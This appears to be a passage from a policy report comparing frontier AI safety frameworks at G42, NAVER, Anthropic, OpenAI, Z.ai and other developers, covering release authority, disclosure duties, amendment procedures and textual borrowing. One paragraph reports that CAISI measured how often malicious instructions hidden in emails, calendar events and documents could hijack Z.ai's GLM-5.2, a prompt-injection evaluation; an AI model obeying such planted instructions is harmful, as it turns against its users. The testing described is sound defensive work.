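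All three companies signed the AIIA commitments, which include designating a leader responsible for AI safety and security and setting up specialised risk assessment teams. That is more than xAI promises about its own leadership. But the institute's assessment does not identify the leader at any of the three companies, and that leader may not have the authority to stop a launch.

In October 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness in its AI laboratory, Seed. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) traces the news to an internal email reported by The Paper, a Chinese news outlet. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, according to Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026). ByteDance moved its Responsible AI team and some members of its Chat team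 into the department. Its tasks include writing specifications for model behaviour, building safety evaluations, running alignment training and monitoring risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats The Paper's description of the department as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Z.ai's Safety Center is older, so the description is fair only if it means the first department with this wider remit. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that ByteDance also began a global search for ten researchers.

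Yan's position gives him direct access to the head of the laboratory, which should help him be heard. But it also lets the person responsible for Seed's models overrule the person responsible for their safety. NAVER avoided this problem by placing its Center under a different executive.

Z.ai (under its former name, Zhipu) and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their boards also have responsibilities under stock-exchange rules. Hong Kong's Corporate Governance Code makes a listed company's board responsible for risk management and internal controls, and expects it to review them at least once a year. Directors of both companies therefore have a general duty to oversee serious risks to the business, but the code does not require them to see a safety evaluation before the company releases a model.

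### Could a Chinese ethics committee block a release?

A more direct check may come from the ethics review measures that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued on April 2, 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that companies, universities and research institutes must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that condition.

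A company can outsource the review to a third-party service centre. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and the same centre cannot carry out both reviews of a project. This makes the second review more independent, though the company's own committee can still conduct the first.

The committee should be able to block a project at the start, because the project needs its review to proceed. Its power over a finished model is less certain. Suppose the committee approves the training of a general-purpose coding model, and tests six months later show that the model can break into well-defended networks. The committee could stop the release if the company treats it as a new project or if the committee reopens its review. If the original approval covers the whole project, the committee might never review the new danger.

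The effect of a review also depends on what reviewers count as an ethical problem. A committee that concentrates on privacy and discrimination could approve a model without considering its ability to help with cyberattacks. Two Chinese institutes plan supporting standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' technical skills, which may settle some of these questions. For now, the measures create a body that the frameworks of G42 and the American developers do not require, but it is unclear whether that body decides on model releases.

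### Has anyone refused or delayed a release?

A named board has real authority if it can stop something that executives want to do, and the best evidence of this would be a case in which it did. G42's announcement and summary record no refusal or delay by its Governance Board, and NAVER's two frameworks record none by its board. The boards' authority is therefore unconfirmed, but the lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence against it, because companies rarely publicise internal refusals and these two may not have had a model dangerous enough to refuse.

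The American companies have delayed some releases and development work, though management seems to have made the decisions. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral, so they probably did not result from a veto by the board or the trust. OpenAI likewise presented its halt to some work on Astra in August as the company's own conclusion. These cases show that executives sometimes accept a costly delay, but not that anyone could have forced them to.

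Z.ai, which had no published framework, announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety and security controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. During the delay, only selected security partners would have access to the model, in controlled environments.

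Axios attributes the decision to "the company" and names no person or committee. The Safety Center may have asked for the delay, or senior executives may have ordered it for security, commercial or political reasons. The incident shows that a developer can delay a release without a published decision structure, but outsiders cannot predict from it who would decide next time.

The terms of the delay also leave it unclear how much authority the decision-maker had. Z.ai announced a fixed period, and Axios doesn't mention any test result that would have extended it. If the new controls had failed on the thirteenth day, someone would have needed the power to postpone the release again. That power matters more for Z.ai than for a company that keeps its weights private, because Z.ai acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public.

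## What must be disclosed, and how can the rules change?

Z.ai chose to announce its delay of GLM-5.3 but did not say who had made the decision. A framework can specify in advance what a developer will disclose and to whom. A government may need to know about a dangerous capability whose details would be unwise to publish, and an outside reviewer needs the evidence behind a company's conclusions. Users mostly need to know when they are dealing with AI and where to report a problem.

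The table lists what the developers promise each audience. The rows for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework use passages that METR reproduced in December 2025, so a dash in those rows means only that METR quotes no such promise.

| Developer | The public | Government | Outside reviewers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yearly transparency report | Cooperation on standards | Yearly external review | Notice of AI output, sometimes through duties on partners |
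| NAVER, 2026 | "Regular" progress reports | Cooperation with South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Advice from independent experts | Explanations, notices and feedback channels |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every three to six months | Policy recommendations on novel weapons | Yearly check of procedures; full review in some cases | – |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Test results and reasoning for major deployments | – | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted | – |
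| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Details of risk assessments at launch | Incident reports required by law | Expert input at OpenAI's discretion | – |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | – | Information about some serious risks, as an aim | Possible disclosure to other organisations | – |
| Microsoft | Capabilities, evaluations and risk level | – | – | – |
| Amazon | Information on evaluations at launch | – | – | – |
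| xAI | Updates to its framework | Law enforcement, if xAI thinks it warranted | – | – |

### Reports to the public

Most US disclosure promises apply only when a company launches a model, so they don't cover models that stay inside the company. Anthropic's policy partly fills this gap. If Anthropic determines between Risk Reports that an internal model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

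Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or someone's privacy, or keep dangerous details from the public, or for other reasons its policy doesn't list. Since July 2026, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic also aims to give a short reason for each one, but warns that many will be very general, so readers may not learn whether the missing material matters.

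For major deployments, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to disclose the scope of the tests, the results in each tracked category and the reasons for deploying. For models above the High threshold, it will also disclose information about safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

OpenAI's second framework adds that the company will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The public could therefore wait much longer than six months for a new report.

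OpenAI went beyond these promises with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it told the public that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The disclosure clause METR quotes concerns deployments, and Astra was still unreleased. The announcement was prompt and useful, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to do the same next time.

### G42's first transparency report

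In February 2025 G42 promised a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments". It published the first one, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), eight months later. The report is about forty pages long and mostly describes procedures. G42 assesses risks before it develops, deploys or buys AI, and has a checklist of more than forty questions for purchases. It also reports that 92% of its full-time employees have completed basic training on AI risks, ethics and the EU's AI Act.

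The report contains no results from tests of G42's models against its biological or cyber thresholds, so a reader cannot tell whether any model has come close to one. It also contains no audit findings, and G42 still writes that it "will conduct" annual external audits. G42 had not necessarily missed a deadline, since its framework was less than a year old. G42 plans to update the report every year, so a second edition would be due around October 2026. Readers should be able to learn from that edition whether the first audit took place.

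G42 could also publish results on the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform it launched alongside its framework to measure the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard covers chemistry, which is not on G42's list of monitored capabilities. Outsiders could learn more from scores on such a platform than from a description of committees, provided that G42 includes its own strongest models.

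The committee descriptions are still useful because they partly answer who can refuse a release. The transparency report describes a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, which must approve frontier uses before deployment and has apparently taken over the Governance Board's work. If the committee finds a project too risky and the team cannot reduce the risk, the project does not proceed. A separate review committee can halt projects in extreme cases. But G42 also makes its Responsible AI Team responsible for signing off on projects, so it is unclear whose decision would stand if they disagreed.

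### Telling the government

Anthropic used to make the most definite promise, with both a trigger and a recipient. Version 2.2 of its policy, as METR quotes it, committed Anthropic to notifying "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 standard.

Version 3.4, the current version of Anthropic's framework, no longer includes the commitment to tell officials when a model reaches a set threshold. The closest provision covers models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share recommendations for detection and response with policymakers. Those recommendations could help a government prepare, but sharing them is different from telling officials that a particular model has reached a threshold. The old threshold was probably much less useful now that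 Anthropic already applies ASL-3 protections, but the company could have replaced it with a higher one. Anthropic may still notify agencies under the separate documents it uses for legal requirements.

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities if a model has reached a critical capability level, the risk to overall public safety is material and unmitigated, and sharing would help the development of safe AI. The company itself would judge whether these conditions are met. Version 3.1 replaced this text in April 2026, so the clause is firm evidence only of the company's position in 2025. xAI writes that it "may" notify law enforcement if it learns of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, which could leave officials very little time to act.

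The passages METR quotes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework include no clause on notifying government. In its second framework, the company promises to report incidents to the authorities within the legal deadlines and to consider whether other outreach is advisable. This adds little to what the law already requires.

G42 and NAVER mention governments mainly as partners. G42 wants to help shape standards, while NAVER (2026) cooperates with South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association. Neither company promises to tell officials about a dangerous test result. Z.ai described a firmer rule about notifying a regulator in a 2025 survey, but outsiders can't check the rule's threshold or exact wording from that answer.

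### Outside reviewers and users

An outside review can make up for redactions if the reviewer sees the full evidence and is free to criticise. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and bars them from having a financial interest in the company. People involved in the review, and their superiors, must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The company also wants to avoid using organisations whose success depends entirely on continued work for AI developers.

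Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company's conduct as well as its analysis, as long as they protect confidential information. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before the reviewers receive it, so a critical comment may come too late to affect the decision. Since July 2026, Anthropic has explicitly allowed different reviewers to read different sections. This makes it easier to find the right expertise, but it may mean that no single outsider sees how the whole argument fits together. A full review is compulsory only in the limited cases described earlier.

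OpenAI leaves more to its own judgement. It will work with outside testers if it decides a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that AI companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. Anthropic's later rules on conflicts of interest address this problem, at least on paper.

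G42's promise of an annual external review could mean two things. In the clause METR quotes, the reviewer examines whether the framework is adequate and compares it with industry standards. In the company's announcement and transparency report, the purpose is to ensure compliance. A reviewer could check either adequacy or compliance without checking the other.

NAVER doesn't promise to publish its independent experts' advice. METR's passages on accountability from the 2024 text mention only internal bodies. The 2026 text includes more commitments to outsiders, mainly users. NAVER promises to provide notices and feedback channels, and to explain how a service uses AI in various ways and at different levels of detail. It doesn't promise to give users the results of its safety evaluations.

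NAVER, for example, says it reviewed the safety of its AI Tab service at every stage from design to launch (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). Lee does not report what NAVER found or whether it changed anything as a result.

### How many Chinese models have published safety results?

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, tried to measure what leading Chinese developers publish. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. They came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

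| Finding | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine models in the second row are also in the first, so only 22 of the 31 results were missing at launch. Another 13 models are in neither the first nor the last row. They presumably had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

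The low figure is good evidence that developers rarely publish safety results, but it depends on what SemiAnalysis counted. If a developer releases one flagship and nine smaller variants, and publishes a safety result only for the flagship, its rate is 10%. The count also goes back to 2021, before any company had published a frontier safety framework. A separate figure for the strongest models of 2026 would be more useful for judging current practice on severe risks.

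The figure also doesn't show how often the companies test. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that they could have tested in private, and details of other tests have been withheld. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, works with the AI Industry Alliance to test Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that some of these tests identified high risks, but that CAICT anonymised most of the results, so customers may not know how a model performed even if its developer does.

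Outsiders can produce some of the missing results when a company publishes a model's weights. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted that Z.ai had reported no agent security results for GLM-5.2. It then measured how often malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack the model. Such a test can reveal a weakness, but not what Z.ai knew before the release.

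SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so its count does not measure a gap with the United States. A fair comparison would apply the same method to American developers, including their small and experimental models. Even if those developers fully complied with their frameworks, their rate might not be near 100%, because Amazon's promise covers only frontier models and OpenAI's covers only major deployments.

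### Who can change the text?

A company can weaken any of these promises by rewriting its framework. The next table compares the procedures for changing a framework. All rows rely on METR's quotations except those for NAVER, Anthropic and OpenAI's second framework. A dash means that no provision is known.

| Document | Who proposes or approves changes? | How often is there a review? | What does the company publish? |
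|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Governance Board proposes; Executive Leadership Committee approves | External review yearly, internal reviews more often | – |
| NAVER, 2026 | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the trust | No fixed interval | New text by its effective date, with a changelog |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group recommends; the usual decision-makers decide | At least yearly | – |
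| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Legal staff oversee changes; material ones go to a board committee and the Irish board | At least yearly | Changes and reasons within 30 days |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes | At least yearly | – |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes | Every six months | Updates on adoption, "where appropriate" |
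| Amazon | – | At least yearly | – |
| Magic | Board approves changes to thresholds, with outside advice | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | Intends to publish updates |

G42's procedure is clear, but it leaves approval of changes to executives on the Executive Leadership Committee, which is also told about serious breaches. If a rule was breached because it was inconvenient, the same people could relax it. Anthropic's executives need board approval for changes, though the trust is only consulted.

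G42 also has an unusual rule that once a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will update the framework to define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards. This prevents a model from passing the highest threshold in the framework before a further one is defined. However, G42 would be writing the new threshold when it already had a model that might soon reach it, and could be tempted to set it high enough to delay the stronger safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a stricter commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

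### What the revisions reveal

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It keeps earlier versions online with dated explanations, and for several revisions it provides a copy that marks every change. This openness has improved the text. After version 3.0 appeared in February 2026, readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities.

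The largest change, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, is also the least well documented. Anthropic lists no redline for it on the version page, and in the changelog calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and directs readers to a separate post. The best way to find out what happened to the promise to notify the US government is to compare the old and new policies directly.

Anthropic has also made a smaller retreat on disclosing non-compliance. In version 2.2, it promised to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. Under version 3.4, it "may" give public notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, but it doesn't promise to. Its board receives quarterly updates. However, Risk Reports must now discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in earlier reports, so some failures should still become public.

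Anthropic's July 2026 revision introduced the duty to disclose redactions, but it also reduced the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. The changelog records both changes, so outsiders can weigh them without relying on the company's overall description of the update.

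OpenAI revises its main framework less often. OpenAI (2023) called its first version a "living document", and the text remains available in AGORA's archive. OpenAI publicly announced the second version sixteen months later. In it, OpenAI promises a review at least once a year, but the review need not lead to a change. The text still carried its April 2025 date in August 2026, so either OpenAI had reviewed it without changing it or the review was late. A short public note after each review would show which was the case.

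NAVER replaced its framework more completely than either of the other two companies. Lee reports that NAVER announced the new text at a safety forum in Seoul on July 8, 2026, where Song Dae-seop, its AI safety policy leader, explained the shift from models to services. NAVER was therefore open about the general direction of the change, and it gives its reasons in the document itself.

NAVER provides no changelog, so readers have to compare the old and new frameworks to discover that the new one drops the three-monthly evaluations, the sixfold trigger and the loss-of-control category. The new framework also has no amendment procedure. NAVER says that newly identified risks will feed back into its taxonomy, but doesn't explain who would approve or remove categories. It promises to report "significant policy developments" in its regular publications, but it is unclear whether these include changes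 to the framework.

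## How much was borrowed from US frameworks?

Some sentences in G42's framework are almost identical to ones Americans had published a few months earlier. NAVER's 2024 text has an unusual testing rule that closely resembles one of Google DeepMind's, and the AIIA commitments repeat parts of the Seoul commitments. These resemblances have different causes, and several of the closest come from advisers or governments rather than from an American developer.

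### Words, structure and ideas

A company can borrow another text's words, its structure or only its ideas. Copied wording is the easiest to prove, because a long or odd string of words rarely occurs twice by chance. A phrase such as "severe risk" is no evidence, since everyone in the field uses it. Shared structure is convincing evidence when it includes an arbitrary choice, such as a particular number. Borrowing is hardest to trace when only the ideas match, because two developers who worry about the same danger may reach the same answer independently. Proving it then requires other evidence, such as a citation, an acknowledgement or a record of contact.

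A text can only borrow from an older one, so the comparison must use the earliest dated version of each document. Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its framework on February 4, 2025, two days before G42 announced its own. Anyone who compared G42's text only with version 2.0 would miss its resemblance to version 1.0, from May 2024.

NAVER (2024) gives June 17, 2024 as its initial publication date but lists the AI Safety Center, which NAVER created in 2026, as its manager. NAVER has therefore edited the file since 2024, so the passages that METR had already copied by March 2025 are safer evidence of the original wording than the rest.

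### G42's closest matches

In early 2025, G42's drafters could consult the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as two texts from outside the companies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes five components of a good policy (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) and points to sample language for each. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) contains a sample commitment for companies or regulators. If an AI model could advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer would have to keep that advice from users and the model's weights from terrorists.

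The table compares G42's wording with the closest text that predates it or may predate it. The quotations from G42, OpenAI and Anthropic come from the March 2025 edition of METR's survey.

| Provision | G42 | Closest text | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse, level 2 | "Even a determined actor should not be able to reliably elicit CBRN weapons advice" | Karnofsky: "a determined actor would reliably fail to elicit such advice from it" | Words |
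| Resistance to theft, level 2 | "highly unlikely that a malicious individual or organization […] could obtain the model weights" | Karnofsky: "highly unlikely that a terrorist individual or organization could obtain the model weights" | Words |
| Duty to oversee the framework | "Ensuring this Framework is designed appropriately and implemented effectively" | Anthropic: "ensuring this policy is designed and implemented effectively" | Words |
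| Amendments | "Changes to this Framework will be proposed by" | Anthropic: "Changes to this policy will be proposed by" | Words |
| Help for beginners | "only introductory biology experience" | OpenAI, 2023: "introductory undergraduate biology course" | Idea and a few words |
| Inadequate security | "further capabilities development of the model must be paused" | METR: "avoid developing further models with such capabilities" | Structure |

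The two matches with Karnofsky are the strongest because they come from neighbouring clauses of his commitment and G42 used both at the same level. G42 changed "terrorist" to "malicious" and added a bracketed list that includes state-sponsored groups. These changes may explain why G42's second security level is so ambitious. Karnofsky wrote the standard with terrorists in mind, and G42 extended it to attackers with far greater resources.

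The matches with Anthropic's policy are nearly as close, but their dates are less certain. METR may have quoted a version of the policy that appeared a few weeks after G42's framework. Anthropic could in theory have copied G42, but the sentences were much more likely already in an earlier version of its policy, such as the one from October 2024.

G42's biological threshold shares the word "introductory" with OpenAI's 2023 text, and both describe help for beginners separately from help with novel threats. Google DeepMind's version 1.0 makes a similar division, with one level for amateurs and known biological threats and another for experts and novel ones. The three developers could have copied one another, but biosecurity specialists commonly separate these dangers, so G42 may not have drawn on any particular framework. The wording of G42's cyber threshold doesn't closely match any of the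 three US frameworks.

G42's paired safeguard levels most resemble version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which has five security levels and four deployment levels. G42 has four of each. Both scales begin with ordinary protections and end with defences against very capable attackers. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced the deployment levels with a single process and used RAND's scale for security. G42 is unlikely to have redesigned its framework in the two days after version 2.0 came out, so version 1.0 is the more plausible source.

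Anthropic is another possible source, since its safety levels also had separate deployment and security standards. G42 also went further than Google DeepMind by describing its levels as "mapped to the Frontier Capability Thresholds". In 2024, as Karnofsky noted, Google DeepMind had not yet specified which safeguards went with which capability levels.

### METR and SaferAI as advisers

G42 credited METR and SaferAI with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". The framework's wording is closest to US sources in those two areas, with governance clauses that resemble Anthropic's and safeguards that resemble Karnofsky's.

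METR had been central to this work from the start. In 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it was already advising several parties on such policies, and it thanked Karnofsky for help with "framing and language". A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) credited METR with formulating the initial request to companies. Google DeepMind thanked METR in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of its framework. An adviser with this history would naturally bring the same concepts, and sometimes the same sentences, to each new client.

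If G42 had copied one company directly, its text would probably contain some of that company's distinctive terms or methods. Anthropic named its levels after biosafety levels, OpenAI scored risk before and after safeguards, and Google DeepMind used the term "Critical Capability Levels". None of these appear in G42's public summary or in the passages METR quotes, but G42's framework does share features with METR's own guide.

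The halt clause is the best example of borrowing. METR wrote in 2023 that a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, and that one that cannot protect the weights should also avoid developing further models with similar capabilities. G42 separates deployment from development in the same way. OpenAI's 2023 policy instead separates them by how much risk remains after safeguards.

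METR's guide also covers much simpler policies for developers who are not at the frontier. G42 starts with benchmarks that are easy to run and conducts in-depth tests only if these cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Magic, the American coding start-up, took a similar approach in a policy that METR had already cited in August 2024. Magic said it would adopt a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. An adviser's template for smaller developers explains G42's resemblance to Magic better than copying from Anthropic does.

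G42 could have copied some wording even though it had help from advisers. In August 2024, METR published extracts from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies side by side, including OpenAI's line about an introductory biology course. G42 could have taken the phrase from that collection, from OpenAI or from a conversation with METR. G42 doesn't distinguish METR's contribution from SaferAI's, and only the drafts or correspondence could show who wrote which sentence. The best explanation is probably that G42 adapted a shared template with METR's help and took some wording from published texts.

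G42 also added its own provision that it may test models designed for a particular language, "such as Arabic or Hindi", in that language. This is sensible for a company that builds Arabic models, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

### NAVER's numbers and its own matrix

NAVER's 2024 text shares few phrases with the American policies of 2023. The most specific resemblance is its rule of testing every three months or after a sixfold increase. Anthropic's 2023 policy contains both numbers, but it required testing after a fourfold increase.

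Google DeepMind's version 1.0, published exactly one month before NAVER's framework, is closer. The company aimed to evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three-month interval alone would be weak evidence of borrowing, since companies review many things quarterly. But sixfold is a much less obvious choice, and the two together make coincidence unlikely.

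NAVER seems to have simplified Google DeepMind's rule. Google DeepMind counted effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, and estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model only 2 to 2.5 times as large. NAVER uses the plain amount of computing, which is easier to read but leaves out that adjustment.

Two broader similarities are weaker evidence of borrowing. NAVER divides AI into hyperscale, frontier and future systems, and won't set a testing schedule for future systems until their capabilities are clearer. Anthropic also initially left the tests for later safety levels undefined. NAVER's three governance layers resemble OpenAI's specialist team, advisory group and final decision-maker. But any company might postpone rules for systems that don't exist yet, and large companies commonly escalate difficult decisions through a committee. NAVER cites its own Korean datasets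 but no other developer's framework, so it may have made these choices independently.

NAVER's risk assessment matrix has no counterpart in the 2023 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. It combines the purpose of a system with its need for safety guardrails:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
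| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

NAVER made a model's intended use part of the risk assessment, so a chemistry model intended for a few vetted laboratories could be assessed differently from a general chatbot with the same knowledge. OpenAI allowed for restricting a dangerous model to trusted parties, but only as one possible safeguard after it had measured the model's risk. NAVER's emphasis on Korean data and on "sovereign AI" suited to each country's culture also did not come from US frameworks.

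### The AIIA commitments and the Seoul commitments

The link between the AIIA and Seoul commitments is easier to establish. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found "sometimes identical language" and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably directly inspired the Chinese text, which came seven months later. Chinese companies had also been approached before the Seoul summit, so they knew about the project even though only Zhipu signed at the time.

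Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024. Sixteen of them had not signed the Seoul commitments. The AIIA restated the commitments in 2025, so the number of signatories may have changed. The table follows Singer's comparison, with details from the Seoul text and the Future of Life Institute's description of the AIIA duties.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments | Change |
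|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming for severe threats | Red-teaming for severe threats | Kept |
| Transparency | Information for governments and the public | Information for governments and the public | Kept |
| Organisation | Staff and resources for safety | A safety leader and specialised risk assessment teams | Kept, with more detail |
| Research and benefits | Research on risks; use of AI on global challenges | Research on risks; use of AI on global challenges | Kept |
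| Security | Controls for unreleased model weights, among other measures | Fuller requirements for data and critical infrastructure | Expanded |
| Open source | No specific line | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects | Added |
| Red lines | Thresholds for intolerable risk | No comparable focus on thresholds | Dropped |
| Response at a red line | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No comparable focus on such a response | Dropped |

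The additions suit the signatories, because Chinese developers are especially competitive in open models and a pledge that left out published weights would not have covered much of their work. Singer suggests that the red lines disappeared because China wanted AI to support its economy and the government didn't want to appear to overregulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but the companies may also have found general duties easier to accept.

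The commitments are presented as a domestic initiative. Singer doesn't take this as evidence that they originated independently, because Chinese policymakers often introduce a domestic version of an international idea before they endorse it abroad. For example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

The alliance borrowed from the Seoul commitments, an international agreement announced by the British and South Korean governments, so the US influence on its text was indirect. METR noted in August 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies containing the main elements of those commitments. The Chinese text left out the thresholds and halt conditions that were central to those policies, so DeepSeek and the other signatories accepted many of the surrounding duties without specifying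 when a developer must stop.

### The Shanghai framework's lines

In July 2025, the Shanghai framework proposed restoring that mechanism. Its yellow and red lines serve much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and critical capability levels. Karnofsky described a similar arrangement, with a "tripwire" capability and a buffer before it. Magic's policy had already used the term "red-line" for a level of risk beyond which the company may pause development.

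This is good evidence of a shared structure, but international discussion explains it at least as well as copying from one company. Chinese and Western scientists had signed joint statements calling for guardrails, and Karnofsky reports that the International Dialogues on AI Safety explored ideas similar to if-then commitments in March 2024. The Seoul commitments had also already called for developers to set thresholds. The Shanghai framework also differs from the American ones because it considers more than a model's capability when placing it in a zone.

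A shared template will be harder to detect in future Chinese frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is available in simplified Chinese, English and French, and it is in the public domain, so a company could copy whole paragraphs without crediting anyone. The example can't explain G42's text, because it draws mainly on a March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, which came out after G42's framework.

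TC260's three classes of risk show little sign of this template, and none of the American developers organises its framework around them. TC260 shares some of the developers' concerns, such as weapons and loss of control, but it could have taken these from the general scientific debate.

### How US developers borrowed from one another

Microsoft's framework contains closer matches to Google DeepMind's than G42's does. In May 2024, Google DeepMind described a model that could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs". Microsoft's threshold for critical autonomy, as METR quoted it in March 2025, uses the same thirteen words. Google DeepMind had changed the ending to "at a competitive cost" in version 2.0, so Microsoft's wording matches the older text. Both companies also list "high-trust developer environments" and describe them as hardened, tamper-resistant workstations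 with enhanced logging.

Microsoft apparently used OpenAI's 2023 policy as well. Both companies grade risk as low, medium, high or critical, and require safeguards to bring a model's risk down to medium before deployment. At the critical level, both refer to an expert developing a "highly dangerous novel threat", though OpenAI wrote "threat vector".

By the same tests, Microsoft borrowed at least as directly from its American competitors as G42 did. Google DeepMind was more open about its influences. Version 1.0 of its framework cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, METR's guide and a British government paper on safety processes.

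Some of this repetition was intentional. METR argued in 2023 that widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and hoped that developers' experience would help shape later standards and regulation. G42 could serve that purpose with borrowed sentences if it also built the tests and safeguards they describe.

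## Which provisions appear on only one side?

Counting its borrowed sentences, G42's framework has few gaps by American standards. In its December 2025 survey, METR found all nine common elements in it and in five of the American frameworks. Amazon's had eight, Magic's seven and xAI's six. NAVER's 2024 text had five, the same number as NVIDIA's and one more than Cohere's. The two non-Western frameworks are therefore near opposite ends of the range.

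The last column of the table applies METR's categories to NAVER's 2026 text.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | G42 | NAVER, 2024 | NAVER, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes | – | – |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes | – | – |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | Yes | Implied at most |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | – | – |
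| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Yes | – | – |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Yes | Yes | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes | General intention only |

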